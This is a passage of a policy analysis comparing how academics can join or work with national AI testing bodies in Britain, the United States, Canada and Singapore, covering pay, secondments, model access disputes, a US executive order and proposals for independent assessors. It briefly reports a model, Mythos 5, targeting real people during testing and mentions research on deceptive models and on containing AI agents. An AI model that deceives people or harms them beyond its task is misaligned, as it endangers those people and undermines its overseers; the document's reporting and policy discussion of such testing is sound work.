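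In its job advert *Chief Research Officer*, UK AISI asked for a significant body of original research on frontier AI, which a professor could have. It listed the job as flexible and the director's as full time. The one-year minimum stay would fit a sabbatical, and the 40% of each month in the office is about two days a week. Neither minimum stay is part of the contract, so the institute could not enforce either.

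A research director has less room for a second post. The rule of three days a week in London leaves two for a university, so an even split is impossible unless university work spills into evenings and weekends, as it often does. By comparison, a German professor on the Karlsruhe model gives about one day a week to the research centre, and a joint appointee at Los Alamos normally gives at most half their time. The British rule therefore favours full leave, which suits the heavy weeks of testing but weakens the tie to the university.

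The department contributes 28.97% of salary to a civil service pension, which comes to £66,631 on the Chief Research Officer's starting salary. Technical staff receive part of their pay as a "technical talent allowance", and the contribution applies only to their base salary. A researcher earning £145,000, of which £70,000 is base salary, would receive a pension contribution of £20,279, rather than the £42,007 due if the full amount were base salary. An academic comparing offers would have to ask how the pay is divided between base salary and allowance.

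The institute hires technical staff from almost any country and sponsors visas, but some jobs require security vetting. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, so a researcher who moved from abroad for a 24-month appointment might become eligible only as the job ended. Professors already at Oxford or Cambridge usually meet this requirement, which is one reason for a testing body to recruit from universities in its own country. The highest level usually requires ten years of residence, which would rule out many of them.

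### Grants and joint projects

Universities also work with UK AISI without lending it staff. *Academic Engagement*, which the institute wrote under its old name, describes a programme in which academics propose a project with a CV and a 500-word statement, and the institute's researchers help them refine it. Projects usually last four to six months. The institute decides case by case whether to provide money or computing power. The academics keep their jobs and do not become civil servants.

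In one early project, the institute worked with Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, to make models less deceptive. In another, it worked with Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University on ways to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Researchers at Oxford and the institute surveyed unlearning methods. Because partners share the results publicly through joint papers, code, datasets or competitions, this work suits doctoral students better than confidential tests would. But the projects last only four to six months, so a doctoral student would need other funding and a wider topic.

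The institute also runs workshops and compiles "problem books" of the research questions that participants thought most important. The first workshops, at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, covered weaknesses in AI software and the misuse of open and closed models. The resulting book helped set priorities for joint projects. A university group can work on a question from the problem books without access to the institute's confidential work.

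The institute's Alignment Project is far larger. By June 2026 it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams around the world, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The same money would have employed more than 140 people for a year at £145,000 plus a full pension contribution, more than doubling the institute's technical staff.

There is a reasonable case for spending the money outside the institute. Many alignment researchers would not move to London, and the institute can fund several rival approaches at once without giving their supporters permanent jobs. Universities also keep the people and equipment that the grants pay for, and the institute might later recruit some of those people. Grants do not help with urgent tests, though, because a team in another country has its own timetable and normally no right to see an unreleased model.

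Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, for example by making the institute a research funder. They want it to develop its own expertise in neglected subjects, such as verifying and tracing the actions of AI agents, in partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. The people best qualified to read the proposals and follow the work of more than 60 teams are probably the ones who run the tests. The objection is weaker if outside experts do most of the reviewing.

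### The access dispute of autumn 2026

US policy showed in 2026 that UK AISI depended on foreign developers. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the Department of Commerce was concerned that people could get around the models' safeguards. The restrictions ended, but they had shown developers that the US government was willing to stop them from serving foreign customers.

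Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September and offered it only to approved American organisations. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, while giving comparable US bodies access. Anthropic promised to work with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. The institute tested Astra, a new OpenAI model, that same week, so it had not lost access to all American models.

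On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the request as covering the models released that week. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg on 25 September.

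The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a serious reason, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers until those weaknesses are fixed. The official also said that reviewing models in the US first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra, unless American reviewers had already finished with it. Outsiders could not easily check what a US review involved, because the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

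On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again give the British government early access without trouble from the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's explanation that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had privately lobbied for the change.

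The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, so the gap for that model was 40 days by the date of the reported reversal. Butcher reports that the institute could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but does not say when it received any particular model.

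### What university ties could and could not do

UK AISI's ties to Oxford and Cambridge gave it no bargaining power over access to unreleased American models, because neither university controls one. A professor on loan to the institute would have been in the same position as any other British tester. American partners such as Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon might have received a model that Anthropic kept within the United States, but testing it for the British government would have defeated the purpose of the White House request.

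The earlier export restrictions would have hindered academic cooperation even more. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes them as a ban on releasing the models to any foreign national. Because such a rule applies to people by nationality, wherever they work, it could exclude a British researcher at an American university as well as one in London.

A university would not have been a good substitute host for confidential tests either, because even the institute had failed to stop Mythos 5 from targeting real people in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

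Cooperation between governments did not prevent the dispute either. According to Transformer, Britain and the United States had agreed in 2025 to strengthen the partnership between their testing bodies and to exchange staff. A British tester seconded to the American centre might have learned more about the US review than any professor could, but would have had to work under American rules.

University ties were more useful for research that does not need early access. Teams with Alignment Project grants could continue their work, as could academics developing better tests or methods of unlearning. After 22 September, anyone could also test the public versions of the newly released models, though normally only with their safeguards on. The public could not test Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not released it.

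Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another alternative. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A university with enough computing power can test open-weight models without a developer's permission, and its results would show what attackers can already use. But the tests would come several months too late to warn a government of a new ability before it becomes public.

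Academics can also criticise a developer or a foreign government more freely than a ministry that depends on both. When Anthropic left the institute out of its tests, the Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". In October Irving, who was no longer the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A professor with a secure university post can speak as openly, although one who hopes for another grant from the institute might hesitate to criticise it.

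## The US testing centre at NIST

The US government's main office for testing frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Unlike Berkeley Lab, which the University of California runs, CAISSI is not run by a university, so academics have to join it individually.

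The Commerce Department announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new job, according to NIST (2025), was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. CIO Dive reported concern at the time about proposed cuts to NIST's budget and the departure of key staff. The centre took its present name in autumn 2026, with much less change to its role than in 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 sentence on the centre's main job, replacing "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

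Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. Chris Fall was its director in May 2026, but by then Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Formally, the centre still reported to NIST's director at the end of September.

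### Ways in for an academic

The nearest American equivalent of a German professor's leave is a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) describes it as a temporary assignment between the federal government and a university, a state, local or tribal government, or another eligible organisation. According to the Partnership's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, an agency can take someone for up to two years without the usual federal hiring process, then extend the loan by up to two more.

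The agency and the university sign an agreement that sets out the professor's duties and who pays. The professor usually stays on the university's payroll, keeps tenure and goes back at the end, which a British academic who resigns to join UK AISI cannot count on. Most loans are full-time secondments, but the law also allows part-time ones, in which the professor works for both institutions at once.

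A loan can also avoid the limits of federal pay scales. In December 2025 the centre advertised for a research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. A professor who earns $240,000 would lose at least $44,800 a year by taking that job. On loan, the same professor could keep the university salary if the two institutions agreed to cover it between them.

Someone who cannot leave the university for long could become a special government employee. This legal status covers temporary staff, paid or unpaid, whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365. That is about half a working year, enough for eight three-week tests. A developer's release date rarely fits a teaching timetable, so the status probably suits a biologist who reviews test questions better than it suits the head of a testing team.

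Federal criminal law on conflicts of interest covers both academics on loan and special government employees. Without an exemption or a waiver, they may not take part in an official matter that affects their own finances or their employer's. A professor with a large shareholding in a developer therefore could not test its models. A professor on loan normally remains a university employee, so they also could not help the centre decide whether to fund a project at their own university.

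Younger researchers can apply for a National Research Council associateship. The National Academies run the programme, which places scientists in federal laboratories. At NIST the post normally lasts two years and is for recent doctoral graduates. Only one of the centre's six teams, Applied Systems, lists the programme, with application rounds in February and August. That team studies how AI systems perform in real use and whether benchmarks measure what they should. Another team, Frontier Assessment, works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations, so an associate would not be closely involved in the confidential tests. This may suit someone who needs publications, because Applied Systems writes peer-reviewed papers.

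The centre also has looser arrangements. When it called for experts in December 2025, it offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. A guest researcher normally stays on the home institution's payroll, so a university could lend someone at its own expense.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring at this time. Employment requires US citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers at American universities, whereas UK AISI hires technical staff from almost any country. Work is in person, in Washington or downtown San Francisco, although some forms of engagement may allow other arrangements. A professor at Berkeley or Stanford could commute to the San Francisco office, but one at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh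 would have to move.

A hiring freeze does not legally prevent loans or special appointments, but it means an academic has to find someone at the centre who wants the help and will do the paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists' *Working with academics*, a guide for agencies, points out that such outreach is rarely in either side's job description.

### What the centre tests

The centre cannot require developers to share their models, so its testing depends on agreements with them. The first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had already renegotiated the earlier ones to match Lutnick's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

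By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, and some were of unreleased models. The total may include assessments of models already on the market, and a three-day automated run counts the same as a month of expert probing, so the total is a poor guide to how thoroughly the centre tests any one model. The centre's access to models seems good, since developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which UK AISI also seeks.

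The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so it needs other agencies for classified knowledge. It brings them together in the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose government experts can take part in evaluations and regularly comment on them. When the Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, the members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and ten national laboratories. A professor with a joint appointment at one of those laboratories might contribute to a test without working for NIST, but would need a security clearance for anything classified.

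Public access to the centre's work became a political issue in June 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole research community, and praised the centre's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for helping American firms avoid unsafe products.

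The centre did not stop publishing altogether. It later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Such a report is easier to publish than one on an unreleased American model because no developer has to consent. The centre also still publishes its methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft guide to measuring uplift. The Los Alamos biology experiment was too small to establish uplift. Comments on the guide are open until 22 February 2027, so a professor can influence it without a contract, a clearance or US citizenship.

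### Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models (Nextgov/FCW, *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*, 2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave the intelligence agencies the central role in testing models for hacking ability.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles signals intelligence and the security of military networks, decides which models qualify.

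The agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when designing this process. When deciding on a model, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, defence officials. NIST is not on that list, although its centre had completed more than 40 evaluations.

A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it early to strengthen their defences. The government helps choose these partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

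An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. By UK AISI's estimates, 30 days would be just enough for automated tests and expert attacks, but not for a study of human uplift. Outside testers, however, have had to work with less than a week.

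The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also warns that attackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models. The order came with no new money. It concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks.

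The White House planned to show the details of its framework only to participating companies, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether any developer had yet handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House had also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models. The centre's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai are therefore the main public American check on such models.

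The voluntary part of the scheme begins only after the NSA has judged a model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers cannot refuse the NSA's label, even if they decline to hand over the model, and the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

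The NSA is also a customer. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the agency has been trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Those duties give the NSA its own reasons to want new hacking models early. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but outsiders cannot see what limits the agencies and developers have agreed on.

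### Should FFRDCs check the NSA?

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed a remedy. Its argument starts with the NSA director, who both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. These decisions determine which models the government asks to see. Nobody outside the process can check them, so errors may go unnoticed, and this weakens the credibility of the whole framework.

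Defenders of the order can give good reasons for letting the NSA run the tests. Its director has to consult other officials, secrecy stops developers from training their models on the benchmark, and few organisations know more about hacking. But none of this provides an outside check, because everyone the director consults is a government official.

The lack of an outside assessor matters most when the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model, because the developer has no reason to object and nobody else knows enough to notice. If the NSA wrongly labels a harmless model as dangerous, the developer has every reason to complain.

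The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint qualified federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the model of FedRAMP, under which the government approves cloud services after an independent assessor examines their security. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

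The case for FFRDCs rests on their sponsoring agreements, which limit outside work and so largely keep them from depending on developers' fees. The institutions that run them face fewer limits. MIT and Carnegie Mellon can accept research money from AI companies, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. MITRE runs two centres for NIST that work with industry to promote the use of AI in manufacturing and in protecting infrastructure (MITRE, 2025). None of this shows that the FFRDCs themselves are biased, but an assessor would have to disclose such ties and keep its testers away from them.

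Independence from the NSA is a harder problem. The federation considers it an advantage that the four centers already work with the agencies that run the benchmark. But this also makes the centers awkward judges, since one that embarrassed the Defense Department would embarrass its own funder. The Center for Communications and Computing is the clearest case because the NSA sponsors it. The center could give the agency a useful second opinion, but that would hardly be outside validation.

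The federation accepts that an assessor would add time and expense, but argues that the four centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The expense does look manageable, since a standing team of 12 would cost $4.8 million a year at a hypothetical $400,000 each with overheads. Staffing may be a tighter limit than money, because Congress has long capped the staff years that defence FFRDCs can work, and new testing would displace other work unless Congress raised the cap.

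Time is the more serious problem. If the NSA needed two weeks to test a model and an FFRDC needed two more to repeat the work, only two of the 30 days would remain for settling a disagreement. The two could work in parallel, but the developer would then have to trust a second site with an unreleased model. FedRAMP is not an encouraging precedent, since its approvals have often taken many months. Its assessors also check services against published requirements, whereas the NSA's benchmark is secret. The public would therefore have to take the assessor's word instead of the agency's.

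A narrower version would avoid most of the delay. An FFRDC that the NSA does not sponsor could examine the benchmark and the threshold before the agency used them, and later retest a sample of the models the agency had cleared. The retests would look for missed dangers that nobody else has a reason to report. All of this work would fall outside the 30 days.

CAISI could also do the checking, because it has agreements in place and staff who already test frontier models. It would have been the natural choice two years ago, but Kratsios and Cairncross now help manage it, and they are among the officials the NSA director consults on each model.

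A new body might be freer of these ties. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department, which could compete with industry for staff in a way that a government office cannot. It would have no obligations to the NSA, but it would need new money and would probably take years to build.

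Either plan could let academics work on testing even when CAISSI has no vacancies. MIT and Carnegie Mellon already run two of the proposed assessors, and their professors could join the work without becoming federal employees. They would still need security clearances, which in practice require US citizenship. A professor who found a flaw in the benchmark could report it to the government but not publish it.

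## Canada and Singapore: AI safety institutes built on universities

Academics who join the British or American testing bodies full time have to leave their universities, at least for a while. Canada and Singapore instead placed much of their AI safety research in universities. Canada set up a small office in a ministry and sent more than half of its first budget to CIFAR, a research charity that funds professors. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) its national AI safety institute.

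### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with CA$50 million over five years. The American centre also used its initials, CAISI, until autumn 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI, the institute has an office in that department for policy and international work. Its research has two streams.

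The government directs the first stream, and the National Research Council (NRC), the federal research organisation, carries it out with Canadian and foreign partners. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects in this stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs the second stream under a contribution agreement, a form of federal funding with conditions attached. Researchers propose projects, and CIFAR chooses among them. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, confirms that the government awarded CIFAR CA$27 million for an "independent" programme. Professors Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto co-direct the programme, guided by a council of researchers and representatives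 from CIFAR and the NRC. The ministry therefore has some influence on the programme through the NRC, but does not run it.

### Professors with CIFAR chairs

CIFAR already had a network of AI professors to draw on. The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme is part of a national AI strategy that began in 2017. Chair holders keep their ordinary university posts and receive five years of CIFAR funding for research and training students, according to CIFAR (2025). Each must belong to one of three national institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto or Amii in Edmonton. CIFAR (2026) counted 143 chairs in May 2026. The government wants nearly 200, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

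AJung Moon, for example, is an associate professor of engineering at McGill University and a core academic member of Mila. Moon develops ways to evaluate the safety of entire robotic systems, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. A researcher's institute can be in a different province from their university. Mo Chen works at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia but belongs to Amii in Alberta.

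Mila, Vector and Amii are independent non-profits that receive public money, not government laboratories, so a chair is not a dual affiliation in the strict sense. The professor gains colleagues and research funds but no second employer, which avoids the German problems with pensions and the *Rückfall*. But the government also gets no claim on the professor's working hours, and chair holders have made no commitment to the Canadian institute to work on AI safety.

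The two programmes overlap when a chair holder wins a safety grant. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, both chair holders and fellows of Amii, did so in February 2026 (Amii, 2026). The safety programme's leaders come from the same small community. Régis belongs to Mila and Papernot to Vector, and both institutes had projects among the programme's 2025 highlights. A co-director can step aside when a colleague applies, but Canada has three main AI institutes and will struggle to find expert reviewers with no ties to any of them.

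### What CIFAR has funded

CIFAR had announced 24 safety projects by the end of March 2026.

| Announced | Type of project | Number | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst projects | 10 | CA$100,000 each for one year |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | CA$700,000 each over two years |
| February 2026 | Alignment projects | 4 | CA$165,000 each for one year |
| March 2026 | Catalyst projects in social sciences and humanities | 8 | Over CA$1 million in total |

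The first two rows add up to CA$2.4 million, the total that Davidson gives for 2025. The 2026 awards bring this to a little over CA$4 million, or about 15% of CIFAR's CA$27 million, some 16 months after the launch. CIFAR may have spent more on workshops, training and staff, but the programme still started slowly for one meant to keep up with frontier AI.

The grants are also small. A Catalyst grant can support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project makes awards several times larger, averaging roughly £450,000. CIFAR contributes to that project through its four alignment grants, which include computing resources and expert support and may be extended for a second year (CIFAR, 2026).

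Most of the early projects deal with harms from AI systems that people already use. One Solution Network works on AI-generated evidence in the courts, and the other on models that handle some dialects worse than others. CIPHER helps civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and Mila's AI Safety Studio develops safeguards for users of companion chatbots. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the co-directors chose to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival. The 2026 alignment grants moved the programme closer to addressing the latter.

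Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed the institute's guidance on containing AI agents, which is probably its most directly useful result for anyone who runs them. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* (2026), the guidance explains how to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, and organisations can adapt it to their own level of risk. The researchers could do this work without access to an unreleased model, and the government officially published it.

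### Which models Canada has tested

When the institute opened, the government had not decided whether to seek pre-release tests of models, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business newspaper. The department's 2025 briefing describes joint tests with other national institutes, to which Canada contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and says the institute jointly published test results in February 2025. The briefing names no models and does not mention early access. The largest named exercise is the Vector Institute's study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

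The institute has an agreement with one developer, the Canadian company Cohere, to collaborate on safety research and testing. Its dealings with OpenAI have been harder. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. In April the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Later that month he said the process was not finished, according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. The dispute concerned OpenAI's safety procedures, so even full access would not have let the institute test an unreleased model.

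Canada did get access to one of the most capable hacking models, but through another agency. *Anthropic gives Canada's national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model* (Reevely and Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon said on 2 June 2026 that Anthropic had authorised the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security to use Mythos. Anthropic was then expanding a programme that lets organisations find and fix weaknesses in their own software, from about 50 participants to about 200. Solomon would not name any other Canadian participants, so the safety institute could have been among them. However, the programme's purpose was defence, and looking for bugs to fix does not necessarily involve measuring how dangerous the model is.

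### Singapore's Digital Trust Centre

Singapore's AI safety institute began as the Digital Trust Centre, a national centre for technologies that help people trust digital systems. The government chose NTU to host it in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore to foster digital identity trust with new research center*. The centre received S$50 million from the National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. Its tasks were to fund research, help universities and companies develop products together, let businesses try out the technology, and train 100 specialists. The grant began on 1 October 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so the funders cannot have set the amount with frontier AI testing in mind.

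The government later made the centre the national AI safety institute as well. Singapore was a member when the international network of institutes first met in November 2024. The centre already had a director, a host university and funding, whereas Britain had to recruit staff for a new organisation one by one.

Lam Kwok Yan, a professor of computing and an associate vice president at NTU, heads both the centre and the safety institute, according to *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). Lam had been on part-time secondment to INTERPOL since August 2020. This is a clearer case of dual affiliation than a Canadian chair, because Lam holds a senior university post and directs a national institute at the same time.

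IMDA is a statutory board, a public body with its own legal status that answers to a ministry. It sets basic policy, deals with other government agencies and represents the institute abroad, while the centre leads the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The research is meant to inform the government's AI rules. A ministry that wants to know whether a type of AI system is safe can therefore consult the researchers through IMDA, without a call for proposals.

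Much of the institute's testing concerns languages. With Japan, it translated local safety benchmarks into several languages. With Canada, it studied whether a model that grades other models' answers is equally consistent in every language. A grader that is more lenient in Malay than in English would make a model look safer in Malay. The institute and South Korea also jointly tested AI agents, including whether they leak data during routine tasks. The institute used Moonshot, its open-source testing tool, for part of this work.

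The institute's overview gives the subjects and partners of these tests but does not name the models or the terms of access. Most of the tests would not need an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off, since they aim to find out how systems behave in ordinary use. Such tests are valuable to a country with four official languages, but they are a poor way to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

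Singapore also uses the institute to bring researchers together. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus*, an AI safety report on the institute's website, had a 14-member steering committee, with members from the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Only Lee Wan Sie of IMDA came from the Singapore government. All the members contributed as individuals, which probably makes it easier for American and Chinese researchers to sign the same text.

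### Academic freedom

A professor with a CIFAR grant works for a university, so a minister cannot fire the professor over an unwelcome finding. A Canadian minister who wanted to pause publication, as officials reportedly did at the American centre, would have to persuade two dozen teams, unless the grant agreements allowed the government to block publication.

Canada also has reasons to want researchers outside the ministry, since the department that houses the institute promotes the country's AI industry. Cohere has a partnership to improve government operations with its products, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The June 2026 strategy also includes a CA$500 million fund that could buy shares in promising Canadian AI companies. A civil servant who found a serious fault in such a company's model would be reporting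 it to a government that might be the company's customer and shareholder.

Universities do not, however, remove every conflict of interest. Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia whose CIFAR chair was renewed in 2026, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build self-improving AI. The Logic reported that the start-up's first investors valued it at US$4 billion. Funders can also shape research without censoring it. The co-directors' early decision to put existential risk aside meant that the programme would not initially fund research on it, though people could still study it.

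The argument is weaker for Singapore, because IMDA helped pay for the centre and leads the institute on the government's side. NTU employs the centre's professors, but their freedom to publish a test would depend on what the university and IMDA have agreed. The centre could also face a conflict of interest, because it encourages companies and academics to develop products together, and some of those companies might one day want it to judge their systems.

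### A state without its own testers

Critics of the Canadian design can answer that freedom to publish is of little use if nobody runs the urgent tests. A grant holder chooses a question months in advance and answers it over a year or two, which is too slow for testing a model before its release. The ministry cannot order a professor at Mila to set aside other work for such a test, and the professor may have no security clearance or secure room.

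The first budget left little for a permanent team. After CIFAR's share, the government had CA$23 million, or CA$4.6 million a year, for the office, the NRC projects and international work. At a hypothetical CA$250,000 per person, including overheads, the whole annual amount would pay for 18 people, a fraction of UK AISI's technical staff.

Canada does have some testers. The NRC stream includes work on evaluating models, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security can use Mythos. The government has also recognised the gap, and on 4 June 2026 it promised the institute another CA$50 million, partly for "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). At the same hypothetical cost, this would employ 40 people for five years if the institute spent it all on staff. A new fellowship programme is meant to bring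 technical experts into government to buy, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Canada could also borrow testers, since it has agreed with Britain to make secondments easier, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

More staff would not guarantee access to the models. Britain lost early access in autumn 2026 despite its large team. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, argues that the most capable systems are often those that companies use internally, where outsiders cannot see them, and wants Canada and the EU to demand visibility together. But a developer has little reason to share an unreleased model with a government that has nobody to test it, so Canada probably needs the staff before it can make much use of the access.

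In September 2026, the Canadian government committed CA$150 million to LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that is building a new kind of AI model (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). This is the government's largest recent investment in AI safety, and one and a half times the total it has promised its AI safety institute. LawZero may produce safer models, but because it builds its own, it is not an obvious choice to evaluate other developers' systems.

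This criticism applies less to Singapore, whose researchers form a single centre with one director and a standing link to a government agency. The centre's weakness is that it is on a campus and invites companies in to experiment, so it would have to keep confidential tests well apart from its other work.

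## Whether dual posts keep researchers in public service

A dual post might keep a researcher in government who would otherwise leave for a university or a company. Computer scientists have argued at length about "dual affiliation", but they used the term for professors who split the week between a university and a company's research laboratory.

### The 2018 dispute

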